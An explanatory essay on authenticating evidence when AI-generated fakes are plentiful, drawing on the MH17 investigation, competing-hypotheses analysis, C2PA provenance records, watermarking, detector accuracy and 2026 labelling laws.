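Suppose the police first see the neighbour's video as a repost on social media. They save it at once, since the platform or the uploader may delete it. For use in court, OHCHR's minimum is to save the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the whole page. Investigators should also record a hash, a string of characters that software computes from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so anyone can later confirm that the saved copy is the one the police collected. They store one copy untouched, work on another, and log everyone who handles them. These precautions help investigators answer accusations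 of later tampering, but they don't show that the video is genuine, since a fake can be preserved in the same way.

A flood of synthetic accounts makes it harder to decide what to save. OHCHR advises against collecting in bulk, because prosecutors may have to review everything and hand much of it to the defence. At the depot, though, the police would want to keep all sixty fakes, since shared mistakes could lead to the person who made them.

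The next step is to find where the item first appeared. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because earlier copies may have disappeared or circulated in private messages. An old copy can settle a case by itself, as it did when a clip of an American airman's supposed capture turned out to be a month older than the crash. Finding the earliest copy is less useful against altered copies of the neighbour's video. If she sent the video to a private group before posting it, the manager could get it there and publish his altered version first.

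Investigators then work out where and when the footage was filmed. In geolocation, they match features such as rooflines, pylons and road markings to maps and satellite images. In chronolocation, they estimate the time, often from the length of the shadows. There may be no useful shadows at 9.40 in the evening, but investigators can also check the delay between the flash and the bang. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the neighbour lives 680 metres from the depot, the bang on her video should come two seconds after the flash. If the flash and bang come together in a clip said to show the same view, the clip is wrong.

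A careful forger can get all of this right, because maps, weather archives and the speed of sound are available to everyone. Investigators therefore also need external corroboration, which compares the item with information outside it. The manager can fake a drone crossing the fence at the right angle and minute, but he can't add it to footage from the council's traffic camera or leave pieces of it in the wreckage once the police have sealed the site. He does control the depot's maintenance log, so a normal temperature reading there is weak evidence, while an alarming one that he forgot to delete would be strong evidence.

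### Telling independent accounts from copies

Corroboration works only if the accounts are independent. OHCHR advises investigators to examine a source's affiliations, income and posting history, and to check for links to anyone involved in the event. Someone who claims to have filmed the drone from a street near the depot should have other posts that place them in the town.

OHCHR also warns about circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from the same original. To detect it, investigators trace each report back to a person who saw the event or a machine that recorded it, then count those original sources. For example, ten articles about the drone that all quote the same guard count as one witness.

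When investigators can't trace where an account came from, they can examine its details. Honest witnesses tend to agree about what was striking and differ about small things, so identical wording suggests that the same person wrote both statements. Investigators can also compare accounts with facts they have kept from the public, such as where in the yard the first flames appeared. A genuine witness may know such a fact, while a forger who works from news reports has to guess.

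### The downing of flight MH17

Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists, who called their territory the Donetsk People's Republic, were fighting the Ukrainian army there. A Dutch-led joint investigation team of police and prosecutors from several countries ran the criminal inquiry.

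The earliest reports were closer to the truth than many later ones. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020), a presentation to the trial judges, a pro-Russian television channel reported within 15 minutes that rebels had shot down a Ukrainian transport plane with a missile. Once it became clear that the plane was an airliner, posts making the same claim disappeared or changed, and by about six o'clock the channel was blaming the Ukrainian army. A story about a Ukrainian fighter jet spread the same day. In intercepted phone calls, separatists first said they had hit a fighter jet. About two hours later, they said they had hit a jet that had just shot down the airliner.

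Investigators tested all the rival explanations, including some that few people had proposed. Two of them involved the Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile fired from a tracked vehicle.

| Explanation | When it surfaced | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb on board | August 2015, in a Russian newspaper | Soot only on the outside of the wreckage; the cockpit recorder's last sound came from outside |
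| A Ukrainian fighter jet | 17 July 2014 | No other aircraft on radar; the only air-to-air missiles that fitted the damage need a jet Ukraine did not have |
| Another missile fired from the ground | Investigators raised it themselves | Only two other types fitted the damage, and neither was in the region |
| A Ukrainian Buk near the village of Zaroshchenske | 21 July 2014, at a Russian press conference | Misdated satellite photos; the village lies outside the calculated launch area |
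| A Ukrainian Buk aimed at an Air India airliner | During the trial | The airliner was out of range, and the missile could not have picked up MH17 instead |

Several of these tests relied on records that people made for other purposes. When MH17 vanished from the screen, a Ukrainian air traffic controller asked his Russian counterpart to replay the radar picture. The Russian controller did so and mentioned no other aircraft. Four days later the Russian defence ministry said radar had shown a fighter jet nearby, but in 2016 Russian officials described the same radar marks as pieces of MH17.

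The prosecutors also gave up the argument that the jet in the Russian story, an Su-25, could not have flown high enough. Various sources put the Su-25's maximum altitude below the 10 kilometres at which MH17 was flying, but Dutch military intelligence had a reliable source who said the jet could reach that height.

Ground and weather conditions contradicted the Russian ministry's satellite photos. The ministry had shown two Ukrainian Buks in a field near Zaroshchenske on 17 July and the same field empty the next day. But a Google Earth image showed that part of that area had been ploughed or disturbed by 16 July, while the ministry's photo showed it untouched. Heavy cloud covered the area on 18 July, so no satellite could have taken such a clear picture that day. Another ministry photo, of a military base near Donetsk, showed trees that had been removed before 2 July.

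Prosecutors asked for the original image files in October 2015. The Russian authorities replied in 2020, a week before the trial opened, that they had not kept the Zaroshchenske images because cloud had covered up to 90 per cent of one and more than 90 per cent of the other. That explanation did not fit the clear pictures their own ministry had presented.

A detail that investigators had not mentioned raised doubts about another piece of Russian evidence. In 2018 they published the serial numbers on two missile parts and asked Russia where the missile had gone. The defence ministry produced records of a missile sent to a unit in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. The records dated its assembly to 24 December 1986, but the recovered engine casing was stamped 15 December, a date the investigators had left out of their request. The mismatch doesn't prove forgery. Even if the records were sound, they covered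 only 1986 and 1987, so they could not establish who had the missile in 2014.

### One launch, many traces

The explanation that held up was that separatists had fired a Buk missile from a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in territory they held. Evidence of the launcher's journey came from people who had no connection to one another. According to The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), photos and videos from four towns showed a Buk launcher on the same Volvo lorry with a white cab. Mobile phones belonging to the men who escorted it moved along the same route, and in calls that morning separatists discussed a Buk that had to go to "Pervomaiske".

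A resident of Torez photographed a trail of smoke from his balcony at 16.25, five minutes after the crash. The Netherlands Forensic Institute examined his camera and memory card and found no sign of tampering, and Dutch meteorologists matched the clouds to satellite images. Someone else had posted photos of a smoke trail seen from another town, Snizhne. Each picture gave only a direction to the smoke, but the two lines crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi.

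Traces on the ground were in the same place. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021) told the court that a satellite image of 16 July showed an unmarked field, while images from 20 and 21 July showed a blackened corner and tracks more than three metres wide. The launcher is 3.25 metres wide. A witness known as X48 said he had seen the launch site burn and a tractor plough it over, and a dark line across the blackened corner looked like ploughing. M58, a separatist fighter, had helped put up one or two tents nearby, and the images showed two white circles where he had drawn two tents on a map.

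The tents have nothing to do with firing a missile, but they support M58's claim to have been there. Someone who invents a launch is unlikely to think of also forging tents on somebody else's satellite image.

Finally, pathologists recovered a steel fragment shaped like a bow tie from the captain's body. Only one type of Buk warhead contains such pieces. The missile's manufacturer, the Russian state company Almaz-Antey, objected that the fragment was too light, since it weighed 5.7 grams and a complete one weighs 8.1. In a test explosion, however, some bow ties weighed only 2.5 grams afterward.

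A real event leaves linked traces like these without anyone arranging them. Somebody promoting the Zaroshchenske story would have needed another convoy, other phones, another smoke trail and another burnt field, as well as the cooperation of people in the area. In an intercepted call in June 2015, a separatist commander told a man from Moscow television that his own side had held the area and nobody had fired from it.

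Each conflicting false story adds to the forger's work. If a convincing account needs six linked traces, the depot manager must forge six to support his drone story. To make sixty rival stories equally convincing, he must forge 360, and each must fit records he can't change. Coordinated fakes take much less work, because each new clip of the drone strengthens the others.

Contradictions between the accounts also help investigators, because proving one account disproves the rest. The Hague court noted that the evidence for Pervomaiskyi already excluded the other possibilities, so it did not have to investigate each one fully. It had applied similar reasoning in November 2020, when it refused a defence request for more investigation of the fighter jet and a Ukrainian Buk (Meduza, *Dutch court refuses to consider alternative explanations for MH17 crash*, 2020).

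### Could somebody have faked it all?

Some of the accused suggested outside the courtroom that somebody had tampered with the pictures and recordings. The judges called it "inconceivable" that anyone could have fabricated so many different kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace.

Generative AI has weakened part of that argument. In an evening, one person could now fake photos of a lorry in four towns and of a smoke trail, along with recordings of a dozen phone calls, all consistent with each other. But those fakes would not put steel in a pilot's body or change the images a satellite operator already holds. The argument now depends more on how many separate organisations hold the evidence than on how much evidence there is.

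The defence had a better objection here, because much of the evidence came from or through the Ukrainian security service, which was on one side of the war. The court answered that the prosecutors had identified which material this was and checked it. For example, mobile phone mast data confirmed the movements that the speakers described in their calls. Experts from countries outside the conflict also examined the pictures and recordings and found no tampering.

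The court applied stricter conditions to Almaz-Antey, which knew the weapon better than anyone but belonged to a state that denied involvement. It would accept the company's calculations only if other experts could follow and reproduce them, and those experts could not. The defence also offered reports from an American agency that reached the same conclusions. The judges found that the agency had repeated Almaz-Antey's results without investigating for itself, so its reports gave those results no independent support.

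Some of the evidence for Pervomaiskyi could have been double-counted in a similar way. Meteorologists, a private blogger, Bellingcat and the investigators all worked out the direction of the Torez smoke trail. Their agreement makes a measurement error unlikely, but a fake photo would have misled all of them. The Snizhne photos are independent support because they came from another place.

The investigators also tried to keep their tests independent of each other. When forensic scientists compared the damage with missiles other than the Buk, they set aside the matches they had already found with Buk parts. Otherwise, an expert who expects a particular answer may find it, and the second test would not independently confirm the first.

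A married couple's testimony is a simpler example of failed independence. They told Russian investigators that they had seen a missile rise from near the town of Amvrosiivka. The Russian authorities said they had interviewed the two separately, but the statements matched almost word for word. The couple also didn't name an exact place, so nobody could check their story against satellite images.

### How long it took

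The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in October 2015 that a Buk missile had destroyed the plane. Its inquiry took 15 months, according to RFE/RL. The trial opened in March 2020 and lasted 32 months, partly because of requests to reinvestigate alternative explanations, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. The verdict came exactly eight years and four months after the crash (van Oosten and Moerdijk, 2023, *The MH17-judgment*).

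The court sentenced three men to life imprisonment in their absence and acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov, according to its press release, *Life imprisonment for causing Flight MH17 to crash* (2022). The court was sure where the missile came from but could not establish what the launcher's crew did, who gave the order to fire or why. In February 2023, the joint investigation team suspended its work because it had too little evidence to prosecute anyone else, according to the Dutch police website.

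In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing. According to its press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), the court referred to facts that the investigation team and the Hague judges had established, so its ruling is not an independent finding of how the plane came down. The ruling adds more about Russia's conduct afterwards. The court found that Russia had disclosed inaccurate or fabricated information, and a summary by its registry describes piecemeal inquiries meant to shift blame to Ukraine. According to the summary, Russia's refusal to cooperate also materially affected the investigation of its armed forces and senior politicians.

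The rival stories therefore did not prevent investigators from identifying the weapon and the launch site, though answering them took years. Russian officials did more to protect the people higher up by staying silent than by releasing false photos, because nobody outside Russia could make them identify the crew.

### Looking for evidence that rules stories out

Many investigators begin with the most likely explanation and collect support for it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, describes a procedure he designed to counter this habit. Analysts list every reasonable explanation, then all the evidence, and draw up a table with the explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. They take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits or contradicts each explanation.

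Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help analysts choose between them, however dramatic it is. At first sight, the holes in MH17's cockpit fit a Buk missile fired from either Zaroshchenske or Pervomaiskyi, but the smoke trail fits only Pervomaiskyi. Analysts then try to disprove each explanation and prefer the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check whether the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that could be wrong, report how likely the other explanations are, and list future findings that would change their minds.

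The procedure can fail badly if analysts enter fabricated items as evidence, even though it looks well suited to a flood because a story gains nothing from having many clips that fit it. Suppose the police at the depot put the neighbour's video and sixty fakes into the table and count contradictions. If all sixty fakes show a drone, sixty items contradict the pump explanation and only one contradicts the drone, so the procedure strongly favours the drone. If each fake shows a different cause, sixty items contradict every explanation, and the result is a tie. The police must therefore check the items before they fill in the table, and enter all the clips from one author as a single item.

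The table has analysts judge evidence one item at a time. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that this discourages them from noticing that items depend on each other.

Experiments on the procedure have given mixed results. In 2008 Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their first idea, but only among participants who had not worked as analysts. Whitesmith (2019) found no such reduction in a test based on an intelligence scenario.

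*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses with colleagues who had not. Those who used the procedure gave less consistent probabilities and were slightly less accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a further analysis of the same experiment covering fifty analysts, suggests a reason. Those who used the procedure were less likely to take account of how common each possibility was to begin with.

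The procedure was at a disadvantage in that experiment because some possibilities were much more common than others, and a table of contradictions doesn't record how common each one is. Investigators at the depot would have the same problem, but they could correct for it by starting with rough odds for each explanation.

These tests are weak evidence of how the procedure handles fakes. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, observe that earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that everyone assumed to be perfectly accurate. The MH17 investigators did much of what Heuer recommends, but they also spent years on checks that a table cannot replace.

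### Where corroboration fails

Corroboration depends on access to the places where traces remain. Investigators could not take soil samples at the possible launch sites until June 2015, nearly a year after the crash, and by then the samples were useless. Residents also had reason to keep quiet. When one user of a walkie-talkie app mentioned a missile from the Russian side on the evening of the crash, others told him to forget it and never repeat it on air. A court can draw conclusions from a refusal of access, as the European Court of Human Rights did after the authorities had kept monitors out of occupied areas. Such a refusal can show that somebody has something to hide, but it is much weaker evidence of what that is.

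M58 gave inconsistent answers about the time, the exact place and the plane's height, and the defence produced a psychologist's report that called him unreliable. The Hague judges gave little weight to those details but believed his account of the launch and of the fighters' horror when they learned what they had hit, partly because photos, phone data and satellite images supported him. If his testimony had been the only evidence, the inconsistencies would have mattered much more.

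The neighbour at the depot has no second witness, but other records could support her. The electricity company's meter might show the pump drawing more and more power in the last hour, and the manager could not alter that reading. If no such record exists and the fire has destroyed the pump, investigators have only her word and her phone.

Coordinated fakes can defeat corroboration if their author chooses the right story. Fighter jets, missiles and convoys leave so many traces that finding none is evidence against them. But a small drone may fly too low for radar, carry no phone, and burn up in the explosion. The police would learn little from finding no trace of it, and several clips, a photo and a voice message would all indicate that it was there. Conflicting fakes protect the manager less, because he soon runs out of causes that leave no trace and has to add tankers, lightning and masked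 men, which investigators can check.

These checks take time, and some decisions have to be made before they are finished. On the night of 17 July 2014, a newsroom had the rebels' boasts, some deleted posts and a story about a fighter jet. The first satellite images of the burnt field dated from three days later, and the scientific work took months. An editor could safely report that the plane had crashed and that the two sides blamed each other, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would have had little more evidence than that.

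In those first hours, saving evidence can matter more than judging it. Some posts claiming responsibility for shooting down a transport plane stayed up for less than a day. Prosecutors could show them to the judges six years later because someone had saved copies.

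## How much can provenance records do?

The saved copies of deleted posts were useful to the MH17 judges because someone could say when the copies were saved and that nobody had changed them since. This kind of history is called an item's provenance. Software can now record part of it automatically when a camera takes a picture or an AI system generates one.

Provenance records can help investigators decide where to start in a flood of fakes. At two hours each, checking sixty fakes takes 120 hours, and checking six hundred takes 1,200. A program can read every file's provenance record in seconds, so if the neighbour's video has a sound record, the police can start with her video however many fakes there are. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe provenance as a way to ask where an item came from instead of whether it looks fake.

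Automatic fake detectors are also quick to run, but they leave people more fakes to check as the number of fakes grows. A detector that catches nine in ten misses six of the sixty, or sixty of the six hundred.

### How a camera signs its footage

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Suppose the neighbour's phone follows it. When she stops filming, the phone computes a hash of the video, as the police do for their saved copies. It puts the hash in a package called a manifest, together with statements such as the time and the model of the phone, and signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number kept in a protected chip. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it. A certificate in the manifest shows which company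 vouches for the key.

If she later trims the video in an editing program that follows the standard, the program adds a second manifest. This one records the trim, refers to the first manifest, and contains a hash of the new version and the program's own signature.

To check the file, a viewer program computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It tests the signature with the public key, looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers, and displays the history. If the manager had moved the smoke to a different building, the hashes would not match. He could avoid the mismatch by deleting the manifest, which would leave an ordinary unsigned file. The standard is therefore better at showing that a file is unaltered than at catching people who alter one.

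A signed file can also show something that never happened. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event took place. The manager could play his drone clip on a good screen and film the screen with a signing phone. The record would be accurate, because this phone did record this video. The timestamp might expose him, since he would be filming after the explosion, but only if it came from an outside server and not from the phone's clock, which he can set back. Some cameras also record distances, which would reveal a flat screen.

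Cameras can also mistakenly sign images they shouldn't. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture containing an image from an unsigned file. A leaked private key would be worse, because its holder could sign sixty fakes as easily as one. But once investigators learned of the leak, they could distrust all sixty at once.

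### Custody apps for human rights evidence

Human rights lawyers had a similar problem before the C2PA existed. Their witnesses filmed on ordinary phones, and courts asked where the files had been since. In 2015 the International Bar Association launched an app for such witnesses, eyeWitness to Atrocities. The app records the time of filming and uses satellite signals, phone masts and nearby wireless networks to record the place. It computes a hash, encrypts the file and lets the user send it to a server, where staff log everyone who handles it. The user can stay anonymous. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders in a case that included photographs taken with the app.

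ProofMode, an app from the privacy software group Guardian Project, gives the user more control. It saves a hash, sensor readings and a signature alongside each picture on the phone, and the user decides who gets them.

A C2PA record travels with the file, and anyone with the right software can check it. With a custody app, an organisation keeps the original on its server, where it stays safe even if every copy online has lost its record, and its staff can testify about it. Both apps help mainly people who expect to witness something. At the depot, smoke rose for forty seconds before the blast, so the neighbour would have reached for her usual camera rather than either app.

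### The marks that AI generators leave

Watermarks label the fakes instead of the genuine footage. A generator can shift many pixel values as it makes a picture, by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that its maker's detector can recognise. The pattern covers the whole picture, so the detector may still recognise it in a cropped or compressed copy. According to Wu and colleagues, Google puts its SynthID watermark on pictures from Nano Banana 2, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 uses both SynthID and C2PA records.

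Companies can also watermark text. Techdirt explains that a language model chooses each piece of text partly by chance, and that its developer can make some choices slightly more likely. In a simple version, a secret key puts half of the possible words on a favoured list, which changes from word to word. Ordinary text would use favoured words about half the time, and marked text perhaps 60 per cent of the time.

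In a 200-word statement, that means about 120 favoured words instead of 100. Ordinary text would contain that many by chance only about three times in a thousand. In a 30-word message, it means 18 instead of 15, which would happen by chance about 18 times in a hundred. A detector might therefore expose a long forged statement from the depot's guard but miss a short forged text message. It might also flag the statement of an honest witness who had asked a chatbot to tidy it up.

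If the manager used commercial generators, a watermark scan could quickly identify many of his sixty fakes. But a file without a watermark isn't necessarily genuine, because someone who runs a downloadable model can switch off its watermark.

The manager could even use watermarks to discredit the neighbour's genuine video. He could upload it to a commercial generator, ask for a tiny change and publish the result. Anyone who tested that copy would find a real watermark and might announce that AI had made the smoke. To disprove this, the police would need her original file or an earlier copy.

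### The limits of detection

For fakes with no mark, investigators have to look for traces in the file itself. Detectors learn these traces from examples, and Jia and colleagues collected results showing how badly they can do on anything unlike those examples. A 2025 detector called SAFE scored about 96 per cent on standard tests and 88 per cent on pictures from generators it had not been trained on. On unfamiliar kinds of picture it scored 59 per cent, not much better than chance.

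Copying a picture can reduce detectors' accuracy more than a new generator does. One test included pictures that had been digitised a second time, for example by photographing a screen. One of the better detectors was 64 per cent accurate on these pictures, compared with 90 per cent overall. Two others scored about 79 per cent overall but only 1.4 and 0.1 per cent on the re-digitised pictures. One older detector did slightly better on the copies. These are published research tools, and commercial ones may be more reliable, but witnesses do pass on footage by filming a screen.

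Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the federal evidence committee on 15 October 2026 that AI images keep improving and that she does not believe a scientific method of detecting them will exist. She also expected watermarks to get better without ever becoming perfect, and pointed out that no single tool can read them all, because companies use separate systems. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee the same day that people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic material, and that producing such output now takes little money or time.

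Both speakers know the subject well. Anderson works with the C2PA, and Norder has worked on Meta's watermarks, including how well they survive ordinary handling and deliberate attacks. But their employers build the generators and have invested in labelling, so they are not neutral judges of a rival approach. Brinsa calls the warning a prediction, not a proof. Anderson's remark about separate systems needs some qualification, since OpenAI now uses Google's watermark.

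Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, a pioneer of image forensics, was on the same panel. Some of his published methods don't depend on the traces of any particular generator, which is a reason to doubt that every test must fail. For example, an examiner can draw a line from each point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it. With a single light source, these lines must meet at one point in the image. A generator that produces convincing texture can still get this geometry wrong, though Anderson's prediction implies that generators will learn it. The shadow test would be hard to apply at the depot at night, with several floodlights and a fire. Farid has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of GetReal, which sells deepfake detection.

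Experts outside the panel have also lost confidence in detectors. In *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 21 AI researchers, policymakers, journalists and others rated five defences against AI disinformation between July and December 2025. They gave detection tools the lowest score, about 3.4 out of 7, and preferred provenance standards and regulation. The sample was small and mostly European, and the scores are opinions, not measurements.

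### The laws on labelling

Lawmakers have mostly required marks on AI output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires providers of generators to add machine-readable marks to their output, and those who use the generators to disclose deepfakes. The marks must be robust and work across systems, as far as is technically feasible. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

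The law firm Steptoe says systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. That period has now ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), it mainly requires providers to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. Two weeks later, a trade publication reported on missing detection tools (Gonzalez, 2026, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*). The law at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, but an amendment that took effect on 30 September removed this threshold and rewrote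 the duties on detection (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*).

Marks help investigators only if they can read them. Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that European providers can meet their duty to mark AI content with marks that only machines can read, using detectors most people cannot access. A police force can probably get access, but a local reporter with a clip of the explosion may not. A legal duty is unlikely to make the manager label his fakes, and he could use a model that adds no mark.

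None of these duties puts a provenance record on the neighbour's video. California will begin to address genuine footage later. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, as amended in 2025, large platforms must check from 1 January 2027 whether content carries provenance data in a widely adopted format. The law will also apply to makers of cameras and other recording devices, but only for devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. Since people keep phones for years, most recordings of an event in 2028 would still come from older devices.

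Facebook is also limiting the reach of AI content that lacks a label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). When people don't admit to using AI, Facebook must decide for itself whether their content is synthetic, which brings back the problem of detection. If it wrongly classed the neighbour's video as AI, fewer people in the town would see the only genuine recording.

### How genuine footage loses its record

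Most genuine footage never had a provenance record. Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photographs since 2025, but millions of older phones and security cameras cannot sign what they capture.

Provenance records can be lost as media spreads. Platforms often compress uploads into new files, and Wu and colleagues warn that compressing a file, converting it or taking a screenshot can strip out the manifest. Jia and colleagues propose measuring a signal's durability as the chance that it stays readable after the route that media actually takes. If each repost had a 90 per cent chance of preserving a record, and the chances were independent, about 59 per cent of records would survive five reposts, but none would survive if one of the platforms stripped every record.

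Witnesses may also remove the record themselves, or refuse to make one, because it can expose them. A manifest with coordinates and a time would lead the manager to the neighbour's house. Even without the coordinates, he could work out the house from the angle of the view. Signatures can also link a person's pictures to one another, which is why the Pixel 10 uses a different key for each photograph. The eyeWitness app protects people better by letting them stay anonymous, but then they may not be available to answer questions in court.

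### The depot with records on some footage

Suppose the police check any items with a valid record first, then the rest in random order. Each check takes two hours and always gives the right answer, and none of the fakes has a record. The table shows the average number of working hours before the police reach a genuine recording. In the last two columns, seven other neighbours also filmed the smoke.

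| Genuine recordings with a surviving record | One genuine, 60 fakes | One genuine, 600 fakes | Eight genuine, 60 fakes | Eight genuine, 600 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 hours | 602 hours | 15 hours | 135 hours |
| 10% | 56 hours | 542 hours | 8 hours | 59 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours | 242 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

With eight genuine recordings and 60 per cent coverage, the size of the flood hardly matters, because the chance that none of the eight has a record is less than one in a thousand. Even 10 per cent coverage gives a 57 per cent chance that at least one does. Coverage helps much less when the neighbour's video is the only genuine recording. The averages for that case also combine two very different outcomes: the police reach her video in two hours if it has a record, but take 62 hours on average to find it among sixty fakes if it doesn't.

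The manager would do better against provenance records with one careful fake than with a flood. If he films his drone clip off a screen and gets a valid signature, the police will open it first, along with the neighbour's video if that is signed. Their two-hour check then has to catch a fake that comes with a true record of when and how it was filmed. He could re-film all sixty clips in an evening, but unlike a single fake, sixty signed recordings that contradict one another would warn the police that a signature proves little here.

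### What happens to unsigned true evidence

A team with a long queue might go further and discard everything without a provenance record. That rule would throw out the neighbour's video nine times in ten at 10 per cent coverage, and four times in ten at 60 per cent.

Investigators might also give a missing record too much weight as evidence of forgery. It should count more against a video when more genuine recordings have records. Suppose the other evidence gives a witness's video an even chance of being genuine, and fakes never have records. If 10 per cent of genuine recordings have one, its absence should lower that chance only to 47 per cent. If 60 per cent have one, the chance should fall to 29 per cent, and if 95 per cent do, to about 5 per cent.

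Those figures are right only if the police know nothing about her phone. If it is an old model that cannot sign, or the file came through a platform that strips records, her video would have no record whether or not it was genuine. The missing record is then not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Investigators should ask whether this particular item would have had a record if it were genuine, just as they ask whether a drone would have left a trace on radar.

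Courts may not always take that step. Brinsa reports that Daniel Capra, who drafts the federal committee's proposals, has suggested facts that could support a deepfake challenge under draft Rule 901(c), including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. A repost of the neighbour's video could have all three even if nobody had tampered with it. Capra also lists independent evidence that contradicts the item. The manager's altered copies are not independent evidence, but his lawyer might present them that way. The Canadian guidance for judges is safer for her, since Lee says judges following it should base the decision on the rest of the evidence and not on speculation.

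Brinsa argues that if files can't prove their own authenticity, courts will rely on their recorded history, which usually belongs to somebody. At the depot it might belong to the manager. His company owns the security cameras, while the neighbour has an old phone and no certificate. If the cameras sign their footage, the manager controls the best-documented recordings of the evening and can withhold them or claim that the fire destroyed them.

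She can still supply provenance in the ordinary way. The police can examine her phone, as Dutch forensic scientists examined the camera and memory card of the man who photographed the smoke trail in Torez. If the police find the original file among others she made that week, and she explains how she filmed it, they will know more about where the video came from than they could learn from a signature alone.
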